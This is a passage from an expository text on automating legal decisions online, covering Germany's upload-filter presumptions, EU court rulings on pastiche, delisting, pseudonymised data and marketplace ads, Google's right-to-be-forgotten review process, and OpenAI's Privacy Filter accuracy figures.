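Germany passed its statute in May 2021, eleven months before the court's ruling. GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), a copy of the act from the country's music licensing society, sets out when a platform must presume that an upload is lawful. The upload has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains less than half of anyone else's work.
2. It combines the borrowed material with other content.
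3. The borrowing is minor, or the user has flagged it as legally permitted.

A borrowing is minor if it earns no more than insignificant income and stays within these limits:

| Material | Limit for a minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Soundtrack | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

Pictures are exempt from the first condition, because quoting half a photograph would rarely make sense.

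An upload that passes goes online, and the platform notifies the rightsholder, who can complain. The platform must then hear both sides, and an impartial human must decide within a week. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) calls the presumption the act's central instrument.

Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor at Bonn, explained to the German parliament that the provision on minor uses is a temporary presumption that a copyright exception applies, rather than an exception itself. The presumption lasts only until somebody has decided the complaint. A 12-second clip may therefore infringe even though it is within the length limit, and a 40-second clip may be lawful.

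### Three uploads

Suppose a studio has asked a platform to block a two-hour film, and three users upload parts of it. None of them earns money from the upload.

| Upload | Less than half the film | Other content added | Minor or flagged | Result at upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds of the film in a two-minute reaction video | Yes | Yes | Minor | Goes online |
| 40-second scene with new comic dialogue | Yes | Yes | Only if the user flags it | Online if flagged, otherwise blocked |
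| 10-second clip with nothing added | Yes | No | Minor | Blocked |

The reaction video goes online without anyone checking whether the user comments on the film or just smiles while it plays. If the studio thinks the clip is only decorative, it has to file a complaint and give its reasons. If the video earned substantial advertising revenue, the user would have to flag it.

The parody exceeds 15 seconds. Before blocking it, the platform must tell the user about the studio's request, explain that the use needs a legal exception, and let her flag it as permitted. If she flags it, the scene goes online based on her claim. If the filter finds the match only after publication, for instance because the studio supplied its reference file late, the parody is presumed lawful for 48 hours even without a flag, so she has time to respond.

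A studio that the platform considers trustworthy can also ask for a fast block, which Brieske and Peukert call the "red button". A person at the studio must check the video and declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the video online would substantially harm the film's commercial exploitation. The platform must then block the video immediately and keep it blocked until it has decided the complaint.

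The 10-second clip is the shortest of the three, but it fails because the user added nothing. This is a sensible guess, since a bare excerpt is rarely a review or a parody, but it will sometimes be wrong. If the user put her criticism in the text below the video, a filter that checked only the video file would detect no added content, and she would have to complain to get the clip restored.

Like the parodist, the reviewer who shows ninety seconds of film in a twelve-minute video would need the flag. With it, a correct match alone would no longer be enough to take her video down or divert her income while the studio judged her objection.

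### What the limits can and can't do

In the first stage, the software measures properties of the file, such as length and proportion. The user supplies the legal claim, and a person examines it if the rightsholder objects. Elkin-Koren's two-stage review depends on the software reporting low confidence. In Germany, a user's flag can stop a filter even when it reports full confidence in its match, so the procedure can also catch cases like Fuller's war-memorial truck. It works only if users know about the flag and dare to use it.

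The limits are crude. A photograph's size in kilobytes depends heavily on compression, so the same picture can fall on either side of the limit. The text limit of 160 characters allows about one long sentence. Frey, another expert who advised the parliament, considered the presumption a proportionate compromise but the text limit too low. The statute also does not specify whether two separate ten-second clips from one film count as twenty seconds.

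Pirates could also misuse the flag. They could show 55 minutes of the two-hour film, add a few minutes of chat, and flag the result as a review, which would meet all three conditions. The studio's main protection is the fast block, and users who repeatedly flag falsely lose the option for a time. Frey also wanted more protection for live sport, because a match loses most of its value within hours. The act lets rightsholders exclude live sport and the first showing of a film from the presumption.

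The act spreads the burden of errors more evenly than the American system does. Platforms must pay authors fair compensation for presumably lawful uses, so authors receive something even when a clip that stays up is infringing. Anyone who wrongly claims somebody else's work or a public-domain work, even through negligence, must compensate the platform and the user. In the United States, the sender of a notice is liable only for knowing misrepresentation. The German act also denies repeat offenders access to the blocking procedures and requires platforms to make best efforts not to block the same public-domain work again, which could help a pianist who keeps receiving claims over Bach.

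### What platforms did with it

Brieske and Peukert checked whether platforms adopted the German system. They collected 514 documents, such as terms of service and help pages, from eight platforms in four rounds between July and November 2021; the act took effect on 1 August. They compared the documents with six duties, including upload filters, the user's flag, complaint procedures and the fast block.

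By November no platform fully complied. All eight had a complaint procedure, but they had one before the act. Seven let rightsholders submit works for automatic blocking, and several had recently expanded their tools. None clearly offered the user's flag. Facebook let users confirm that a use was authorised, but only after it had removed the content, and YouTube's documents did not make clear whether a user's objection at upload would get the video published. No platform publicly described the fast block, although rightsholders who had signed up may have been able to see it.

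The researchers did not upload test videos, and they ended their study less than four months after the act took effect, while the Polish case was still undecided. Some platforms may have been waiting for the ruling or have changed their systems since. The study therefore can't show how often the 15-second limit produces a wrong result. Measuring that would require uploading material of known legal status, as Bechtold and colleagues did with Content ID.

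Their explanation for the uneven compliance is convincing. A platform that fails to block infringing uploads can owe damages to copyright holders, while one that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads faces at most a court order to stop, which only a registered users' association can request under the act. Failing to protect lawful uploads therefore costs a company much less, even though the Court of Justice of the European Union reads that duty as the stricter of the two.

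### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The German limits postpone the question of whether an exception applies, but a person who receives a complaint still has to decide. In April 2026, the CJEU clarified the test for one exception, pastiche, in a dispute that had lasted more than 20 years. The makers of the 1997 song "Nur mir" had copied about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" and looped them.

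Under the ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces in part, a pastiche must

- evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it;
- use some of that work's characteristic elements that copyright protects; and
- engage with the work in an "artistic or creative dialogue" that is recognisable as such.

The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The exception does not cover every creative reuse. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), it excludes plagiarism and hidden imitation. The German Federal Court of Justice still has to decide the case, though it has already noted findings that "Nur mir" engages artistically with the original. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, many commentators welcomed the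 judgment as a victory for artistic reuse.

The ruling makes the exception easier to automate in one respect, because the test is whether somebody familiar with the original would recognise a pastiche, not whether the artist intended one. A musician's intention isn't in the uploaded file, but if the rightsholder has supplied a reference copy, a developer could ask a language model to compare the two songs and check its answers against the reactions of people who know the original. The labels would then come from those reactions instead of a handful of court decisions. Somebody would still have to choose a threshold, because the ruling does not establish what should happen if 60 in 100 Kraftwerk listeners recognise a dialogue between the songs.

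The other parts of the test are harder for software to apply. Pirates shift the pitch of a song to escape detection, but musicians also do it to make something new. An open tribute and a concealed copy may use the same two seconds of a song. Software can measure how much the sound has changed, but the law requires a judgment about whether the change responds to the original.

The length of the sample helps very little here. "Nur mir" was a commercial release, so it would not count as a minor use under the German act however short the sample was. If an amateur did the same thing, a programmer would have to decide whether a two-second sample repeated throughout a three-minute song counts as two seconds of use or three minutes. If the use was too long, the amateur would have to rely on the flag, and if there was a complaint, a reviewer would have to apply the test of dialogue within a week.

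### Human review and error rates for every platform

The EU's Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024, extends some of these protections beyond copyright. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove content, restrict payments or suspend an account. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. (Separate EU rules limit automated decisions about people, such as those based on their personal data.)

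The Digital Services Act requires less than Germany's law, under which impartial people must make the decision themselves. Under the Act, software could recommend a result and an employee could approve it. An employee reviewing a parody would need at least the video, the original and the user's explanation for that approval to add anything to the software's recommendation.

Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and "the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these figures down by the EU's official languages. Since early 2026 reports have followed a common template, which makes them easier to compare, but companies may still count errors differently. One might have staff recheck a random sample of decisions, while another might count only the decisions it reversed after complaints, which would miss errors that users never contested.

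An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in the cases that need judgment. Suppose a platform's software takes a million actions in six months. Of these, 980,000 are against spam, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 20,000 are against copyrighted clips, with an error rate of 20%. The software has made 980 mistakes about spam and 4,000 about copyright, so its overall error rate is about 0.5%. That figure is accurate, but a film reviewer could learn almost nothing from it about how likely the software is to make a mistake about her clips.

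The act also created a public database of moderation decisions, which relies on platforms' own reports. YouTube submitted over 946,000 decisions on intellectual property in the 30 days before 27 July 2024, more than any other very large platform, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024). Content ID made about 2.2 billion claims worldwide that year, or roughly 183 million a month. Part of the difference arises because the database covers only the EU and most claims leave the video online. But the blog describes research suggesting that YouTube's disclosed figures may also understate its copyright moderation. An error rate calculated from the disclosed decisions would miss any mistakes in undisclosed ones.

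## Google's handling of right-to-be-forgotten requests

Until at least 2019, people at Google reviewed every request to delist a page from searches for someone's name, whereas automated copyright claims usually take effect before anyone has looked at them. Google's current help pages describe software that handles some delisting requests without a reviewer. How many more it could handle depends on a legal test that judges have made much more detailed since 2014, mostly by adding factors to weigh.

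### An old auction notice

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices of a forced sale of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. He first asked the newspaper to remove the information, without success, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*.

In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), the CJEU ruled that a search engine may have to remove links to pages about a person from the results of a search for their name, even if a newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online. Such a search gives anyone a "more or less detailed profile" of the person, drawn from pages that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The search engine's economic interest alone cannot justify this interference with the person's rights. But removing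 links also affects people who want the information, so the search engine has to find a "fair balance". The person's rights generally prevail, but the result may depend on the nature of the information, how sensitive it is, and the public's interest in it, which varies with the person's role in public life.

The court also said that showing accurate information can start out lawful and become unlawful over time, once the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" (quoted in The Next Web, 2014). In *Searching for the right balance* (2014), David Drummond, then Google's chief legal officer, called these "very vague and subjective tests".

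### What later judgments added

Two later judgments made the test more specific. The first, *GC v CNIL*, concerned four people whom the French data protection authority had declined to help. According to the CJEU's press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data applies also* (2019), a link to sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or sex life, can stay only if it is "strictly necessary" for the public's freedom of information. If a page describes an earlier stage of criminal proceedings and no longer matches the current situation, the search engine has to consider, among other things:

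- what the offence was and how serious it was;
- how far the case went and how it ended;
- how long ago it happened;
- how the person has behaved in the past, and any public role they have;
- whether the public still has an interest in the information when the request arrives;
- what the page says and how it presents it; and
- how the page affects the person.

The newspaper report about the man with the old conviction covers only a few of these.

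The judgment also created an outcome between delisting and refusal. Even if the link stays, the search engine must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about it at the top. For example, if an appeal court quashed someone's conviction, a page reporting this must come first. A classifier that can only output "delist" or "refuse" cannot produce this outcome.

In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that they considered inaccurate, and Google replied that it did not know whether the articles were inaccurate. According to the CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the ruling requires the requester to show that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. The requester needs to provide only the evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and doesn't need to have won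 a case against the publisher. The search engine must delist the page if that evidence is good enough, but it can refuse if the inaccuracy isn't obvious, in which case the requester can go to a regulator or a court.

The court added that a search engine need not look for facts that the request does not substantiate. This makes delisting easier to automate than fair use, where a missing licence or a fact about the market can decide the case even if nobody mentions it. But the evidence comes from one side. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff, describes a businessman with a conviction for benefit fraud who sent Google documents that appeared to show his acquittal. Reviewers delisted 150 pages. When he later asked Google to delist reports that he had been convicted of forging court documents about that acquittal, the reviewers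 checked the papers again and restored all the links.

### Google's four questions

Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* set out four steps for evaluating a request:

1. Has the requester supplied everything Google needs to decide?
2. Is the requester linked to a European country, for example as a resident or citizen?
3. Does a search for the requester's name bring up the pages, and do they contain that name?
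4. Is the information inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive, and does the public have an interest in finding it by searching for the name?

Software can answer much of the first question by checking whether the web address is complete and whether Google has indexed the page. Requesters often give an incomplete address, such as facebook.com instead of the address of a profile. Bertram and colleagues report that 25.8% of requests since 2016 failed because of requester errors. It is harder for software to check whether an explanation is detailed enough, because that depends on what information is needed to answer the fourth question.

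Requesters must choose a relevant country on Google's form to show a connection to Europe, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Responds to ‘Right to Be Forgotten’ Questionnaire* (2014). A program can confirm that someone chose France, but not that they live there.

When a search for a requester's name returned a page that didn't mention the requester, Google delisted the page in 100% of cases, because the public had no interest in the connection. A programmer who saw only the third question, whether the page contains the name, could easily write the check but might reject every such request. The same kind of hidden choice led 52 programmers to write very different speeding programs, but here Google has published the answer.

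About 15% of the URLs that people submitted to Google from 2016 to May 2019 led to pages that didn't contain the requester's name. Together with erroneous requests, these made up roughly two-fifths of the URLs. Software could have handled most of them without weighing anyone's interests.

The fourth question is a standard, so answering it means weighing several factors. Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* lists factors such as the requester's public role, the source and age of the information, its sensitivity, and its usefulness to people searching for the name, and says none of them is absolute. Even age is a weak guide to whether information should be delisted. A report about a forthcoming trial can be out of date within weeks if the trial ends without a conviction, while Google says it will hardly ever delist anything about a head of government, however old.

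A 2018 case in the English High Court shows that a delisting decision can depend on facts outside the page. Two people wanted Google to delist reports of their convictions, both of which were "spent", meaning that the law on rehabilitating offenders treated the convictions as in the past. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the judge ordered Google to delist the pages about only one claimant after a seven-day trial. That claimant had committed the less serious offence, not for financial gain, and seemed repentant. The other had committed a serious offence of dishonesty, still wouldn't fully accept responsibility, and struck the judge as an evasive witness. A classifier could have learned about the offences from the press reports, but not about the remorse. Google's reviewers couldn't have observed the remorse either because, as Google points out, the company cannot call witnesses or take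 sworn evidence.

### From manual review to automated triage

In July 2014 Drummond wrote that a team was reviewing each application individually, "in most cases with limited information and almost no context". The 2019 study reported that Google assigned every request to at least one reviewer and that "there is no automation in the decision making process".

Google's FAQ now attributes decisions to "a combination of automation and Google LLC staff". Software first sorts requests into those straightforward enough for automation and those that should go to a reviewer, who may work for an outside contractor. Difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers.

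Google gives no date for the change to automation, and its pages conflict on whether it has happened. Its transparency report, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, still described a manual review of requests in 2025, as did the British-English version of its *Right to be forgotten overview* in August 2026. These pages may be outdated, so they can't show that automation started later. The public record establishes only that it began after the 2019 study.

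Google's only example of a straightforward case is "an erroneous request". Neither the FAQ nor the overview gives an error rate or the share of requests that software decides alone, though the overview refers readers to Google's Legal Help Center for more on automation. The published description doesn't settle whether the software applies something close to rules or the public-interest standard itself. It applies something close to rules if Google automates only erroneous requests and pages that don't contain the requester's name, but it applies the standard if "straightforward" also covers cases in which a model's prediction about the public interest has high confidence.

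Google receives few enough requests that people could answer the fourth question without automation. Bertram and colleagues found that 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 URLs between May 2014 and May 2019, and that Google delisted 44.5% of the URLs. From 2015 onwards, requests covered about 47,000 URLs a month. If each URL took ten minutes, about 50 people working full time could review them all. Copyright requests are far too numerous for a team that size. The median decision time also fell from 85 days in the first two months to six days after January 2017.

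Later totals are less certain. Google's *Submission to the public consultation on Guidelines 5/2019*, written after the study came out, reported almost 900,000 requests covering nearly 3.5 million URLs, with 46% removed. In 2025, Google's transparency report stated that 1% of requesters accounted for about 20% of URLs, or 1.4 million, which implies a total of about 7 million. The report dates that figure to January 2018, which can't be right if the study counted only 3.2 million URLs by mid-2019. Even a total of 7 million would not change the staffing estimate much, because it implies roughly 50,000 URLs a month since mid-2019.

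### What the reviewers' labels could teach a classifier

In January 2016 Google's reviewers began attaching labels to each URL, recording the kind of site, the kind of requester and what the page contained. Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* presents the labels as a way to inform the public, but they also look like ready-made training data. The study gives these results for page content, leaving out erroneous requests:

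| What the page contained | URLs | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the requester's name | 278,087 | 100.0% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as health | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Something the requester wrote | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
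| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Political activity | 48,784 | 3.4% |

A program that knew only this label and always chose the more common outcome for it, such as delisting home addresses and refusing political pages, would have matched Google's decision for about 81% of the URLs. But it would have refused every request about a crime, matching Google's decision on only 52% of them. For the man with the fraud conviction, a lot would depend on whether the reviewer chose "crime" or "professional wrongdoing", because Google delisted pages labelled "crime" more than twice as often.

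A modern language model could read the page, the request and any court papers, and would surely do better than this. But it would still learn to predict Google's decisions, which reflect several things besides the balance between privacy and public interest.

Google refuses some requests for reasons unrelated to the balance between privacy and public interest. For example, it may refuse to delist a Facebook profile because the owner can hide it in Facebook's settings. A model trained only on outcomes might incorrectly associate Facebook profiles with strong public interest.

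A few requesters can also skew the pattern of refusals. Google refused most requests about certain adult sites, which Bertram and colleagues attribute to a handful of people who made most of the requests and were still working as adult performers. In another case, Google delisted nude images of a former performer who had changed careers. A model trained on the refusals could learn to reject requests about adult sites and wrongly reject hers.

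The thousand most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, submitted 16.3% of the URLs but obtained 23.4% of the delistings, which implies a success rate of about 64%, against 41% for everyone else. They may have chosen stronger cases or explained them better. Either way, a model could improve its predictions by favouring requests that read as if a lawyer had written them.

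Delisting rates also varied by country, from 25% to 53%, and Google complains that national regulators and courts reach different results on very similar facts. The labelled decisions in the study predate both *GC v CNIL* and *TU and RE v Google*, so a model trained on them would not reflect either judgment.

### Who checks the decisions

Google's handling of these requests matters more because courts and regulators have not corrected many of its decisions. In its submission, Google said that requests and orders from regulators after complaints made up "much less than 1%" of all requests. That is fewer than 9,000 out of 900,000, and Google says the regulators agreed with it in the vast majority of those cases. According to IT Pro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links*, the UK regulator also thought Google was mostly getting the balance right, but it still asked the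 company to revise its decision in a "significant number of cases".

This is some evidence that Google's refusals are reasonable, and better evidence than the dispute rates for Content ID, because an outside body reviewed the cases. But it covers only people who chose to complain, and it misses requests that Google wrongly granted, since the people who made them have no reason to go to a regulator. The publisher might object, and Google has argued that site owners are better placed than search engines to spot fraudulent requests. But since early 2024, Google's notices to site owners have no longer identified the delisted page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). Owners can still ask for another review, but they would first have to work out which page was delisted.

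Training a model on the corrected cases therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Nearly all the corrections would turn refusals into delistings, so the model would learn to delist more often, whether or not Google had refused too many requests overall.

A classifier could reasonably imitate past practice in some categories. For example, hardly anyone needs a stranger's home address from a directory site, the relevant facts are on the page, and Google's reviewers nearly always agreed to delist. Consistency also matters, and a model could find similar requests that reviewers had decided differently. For crime and professional wrongdoing, Google would need labels from outside the company. It could give regulators a random sample of requests, including ones it had granted, and ask them to decide each one without seeing Google's answer. The rate at which regulators from different countries disagreed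 would also indicate how much agreement anyone could expect from software.

### Whether the law allows an automated refusal

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

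It isn't obvious that a refusal to delist qualifies. Google could argue that a refusal changes nothing, since the link was there before the man complained. But the refusal determines whether he can exercise a legal right, and the CJEU said in *Google Spain* that a search engine's processing is "liable to affect significantly" a person's privacy when somebody searches for their name. That passage is about search results, not the handling of requests, so it supports his case without settling it. His argument is strong if software rejected his request because of a public interest in his conviction, but weak if it rejected the request only because the web address was incomplete, since he can correct the address and try again.

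None of the exceptions fits well. The man has no contract with Google. The GDPR obliges Google to decide his request, but that obligation does not authorise it to leave the decision to software. Google could ask for explicit consent on its form, but consent must be freely given, so Google would presumably have to offer a human decision to anyone who declined.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. There, one company produced the score and another used it, whereas Google would both produce the recommendation and act on it. Still, Google would have a weak defence if its reviewer almost always followed the classifier's recommendations to refuse requests.

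Article 22 protects only the person the data is about, so a newspaper that loses a link has no claim under it, and neither do readers who can no longer find the story. Google would therefore run much less legal risk by letting software grant requests than by letting it refuse them, even though a wrongly granted request is the mistake that people outside Google are least likely to notice.

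## Detecting personal data and judging whether its use is lawful

Someone who asks Google to delist a page gives their name and the page's address, so Google doesn't have to search for the personal data. A company with millions of emails or advertisements must find the personal data in them before it can decide whether it may store, share or publish them. Software has become good at finding names and phone numbers in text. Judging whether a particular use of them is lawful is a separate task that often depends on facts the text doesn't contain.

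### A label for each piece of text

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that detects and masks personal information and is small enough to run on a laptop. In its model card, the document that describes the model and its tests, OpenAI (2026) defines eight labels:

- the name of a private person, including usernames;
- a private person's address;
- a private person's email address;
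- a private person's phone number;
- a web or IP address that identifies a private person or is meant for a private audience;
- a date of birth or other date that identifies a private person;
- an account number, such as a credit card number; and
- a secret, such as a password.

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability for each of 33 classes. One class means there is nothing to mask. The other 32 combine the eight labels with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an item, or a whole item of one token. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should be the beginning of a name and "Morgan" the end of it. The software then chooses the most plausible sequence of classes for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as a name that ends before it begins.

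Users can adjust this last step to mask more or less text. Masking more increases recall but also hides more harmless words. A hospital that publishes patients' notes would probably accept that, while a lawyer who needs to follow a long email exchange might not.

### How much it finds

OpenAI tested the model on three public datasets and measured precision and recall token by token against each dataset's labels.

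| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| The same texts, with corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Artificial legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same kind of questions, after extra training | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The corrected labels in the second row deserve some caution. When Privacy Filter masked something that the dataset had not labelled, OpenAI used another of its models, GPT-5.4, to judge whether the label was missing, and excluded about 10,000 items as a result. People agreed with all 100 of the judgments they checked. But every excluded item had counted as a Privacy Filter mistake, so excluding them could only improve its score. OpenAI tried the same method on items that Privacy Filter had missed, found that people agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time,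 and left those labels unchanged.

The low precision on legal and medical questions comes partly from a difference in definitions. In that dataset, information counts as personal only if it is about the person asking the question. If a woman asks about her sister's illness and mentions the sister's name, Privacy Filter masks the name, which is scored as an error. Extra training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both measures to about 96%. A developer can therefore change what the model treats as personal with little extra training, but someone has to decide what should count as personal.

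Privacy Filter also relies heavily on nearby words. On invented examples, it found 92% of phone numbers when the text identified them as phone numbers beforehand, 57% when the text did so afterwards, and 32% when it didn't do so at all. Recall was only 67% on examples that spelled out digits as words, which someone publishing another person's number could easily do.

The model card warns against treating the filter as "a legal determination system" or as a guarantee of anonymity. It recommends keeping human review for sensitive material such as medical and legal records.

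### What the labels leave out

Under EU law, any type of information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. It can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect, according to a 2025 CJEU judgment reproduced in the legal database Lexploria. Opinions can also be personal data. For example, an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner, whose opinion they express.

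The filter's labels and the EU definition overlap, but each covers things that the other leaves out.

| Text | Labels that apply | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A private person's name and home address | Name, address | Personal data |
| A password for a company's server | Secret | Usually not personal data |
| A head of government's name and religion | None | Personal data, of an especially protected kind |
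| "The village's only dentist is being treated for alcoholism" | None | Personal data for anyone who can work out who the dentist is |

The filter is meant to leave information about public figures readable, which makes sense for many users. But a politician's name is still personal data under the GDPR, and her public role matters in deciding whether a particular use of it is lawful.

The dentist example shows a different gap. A developer could train the model to label illnesses, but the sentence names no one, and whether it identifies anyone depends on how many dentists the village has. The CJEU considered a similar problem in a case about an EU body's press release that described a person without naming them. The court asked whether readers could reasonably identify the person by combining the release's statements with information on the internet.

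Even the filter's own labels are hard to apply consistently. In a sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date, although the date identifies nobody.

### The same comment in different hands

The 2025 judgment concerned comments that were personal data for one organisation and possibly not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte without the writers' names. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, explains that each comment carried a random 33-character code and that Deloitte had no way to link the comments to the writers' identifying data. Several of those affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),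 which oversees EU bodies, that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes while somebody keeps the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued that such data are always personal because the key exists. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the view that pseudonymised data are personal "in all cases and for every person".

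Suppose that one comment reads: "I sold my bakery in Burgos and put everything into the bank's shares."

| Who has the comment | What else they have | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The SRB | The key that links codes to names | Yes |
| Deloitte | The code, but no key | Perhaps not, if it has no realistic way to identify the writer |
| A newspaper in Burgos that receives it from Deloitte | Local knowledge of who sold a bakery | Yes, if it could reasonably work out who wrote it |

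If Deloitte passed the comment to a newspaper that could identify the baker, the comment would also be personal data for that transfer. The court assessed the duty to inform people of their data's recipients only from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the writers, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

A filter that receives only the text would give the same answer in all three offices. To follow the judgment, it would also need information about what other data the holder has or could lawfully obtain, and how much time and money identification would take. The answer for the same text can also change over time, because the test depends on the available technology. A language model may now do in a few minutes a search that would have taken an investigator weeks in 2017.

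The EU courts never decided whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The CJEU sent the rest of the case back to a lower court, and the parties withdrew it in December 2025. LaCasse, in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*, quotes an EDPS official who still considers the CJEU's judgment "fully valid and binding".

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR, part of its "digital omnibus", would have written this approach into the definition of personal data. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text from the Council of the EU deleted both. The blog had supported the changes, partly so that the bodies enforcing the law would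 not be the only ones defining its scope.

The member states' agreed position also does not change the definition, but White notes that it adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament could still try to restore the Commission's wording. Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

Keeping the definition leaves the SRB judgment in place, because the court was interpreting essentially the same words. It also means developers get no official list of techniques that make personal data non-personal, so for now companies have to judge case by case who can identify whom.

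### Checking advertisements before publication

In August 2018 somebody used publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace, to falsely advertise a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court then ruled for the company because it had only hosted the advertisement.

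The CJEU took a much stricter view, according to its press release on the ruling, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). It held that the marketplace is itself a controller of the personal data in its advertisements and cannot rely on the usual exemption for hosting companies. The ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* sets out, requires a marketplace to take these steps before it publishes anything:

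1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life.
2. Verify whether the advertiser is the person the data are about.
3. If not, refuse the advertisement, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in the GDPR applies.

It must also take measures against other sites copying such advertisements.

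Privacy Filter would probably have found the woman's phone number, but none of its labels covers a claim about somebody's sex life. A marketplace would therefore need a different classifier, and its developers would have to decide what counts as sensitive data. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points out that a claim about someone's sex life is sensitive whether or not it is true, and that the limits of the category are unclear. For example, a seller who writes that she no longer needs her wheelchair after an operation has arguably published health data about herself.

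Finding the sensitive advertisements doesn't show which ones are lawful. If the woman had placed an advertisement with the same words and photographs herself, the marketplace could have published it. The second step therefore needs proof of the advertiser's identity. Even that may not be enough, because a man could prove who he is and still upload photographs of someone else. The marketplace would then have to compare his face with the photographs or ask for evidence of consent.

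The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends on how rare sensitive advertisements are. Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 advertisements a day, of which 500 contain sensitive data, and its classifier finds 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 475 sensitive advertisements and 1,990 ordinary ones, and it misses 25. A wrong flag does less damage here than a wrong copyright block, because the seller can usually prove her identity and carry on. But she can no longer advertise anonymously, and some sellers of ordinary goods may go elsewhere. Each of the 25 missed advertisements could do the kind of harm that Russmedia's one-hour response failed to prevent.

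In the Polish case on upload filters, the CJEU said that a platform can't be required to block material if finding it unlawful would take an independent assessment. *Russmedia* requires less judgment than it might appear to, because the marketplace can refuse whenever the advertiser fails to prove consent. But the GDPR also makes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public", and checking that could take some investigation. To avoid this work, a marketplace could refuse every flagged advertisement that names someone other than the advertiser.

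Critics of the ruling concentrate on how much a marketplace has to scan. heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* predicts that companies will have to check every new post, if only to find out whether it contains sensitive data. EU law prohibits general monitoring duties. The court said that these checks are not general monitoring, but Woods notes that it did not explain why. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* warns that a human reviewer looking for sensitive data may also come across fraud or copyright infringement, and the company could then lose its legal protection for those because it knows about them. Large platforms can adapt their existing filters, but many smaller ones can't, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*.

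The ruling's scope is also uncertain. It concerned a marketplace with anonymous advertisers and terms that let it reuse their content. Woods notes that many other services have similar features, so the same duties could apply to ordinary posts.

### Five facts about a disclosure

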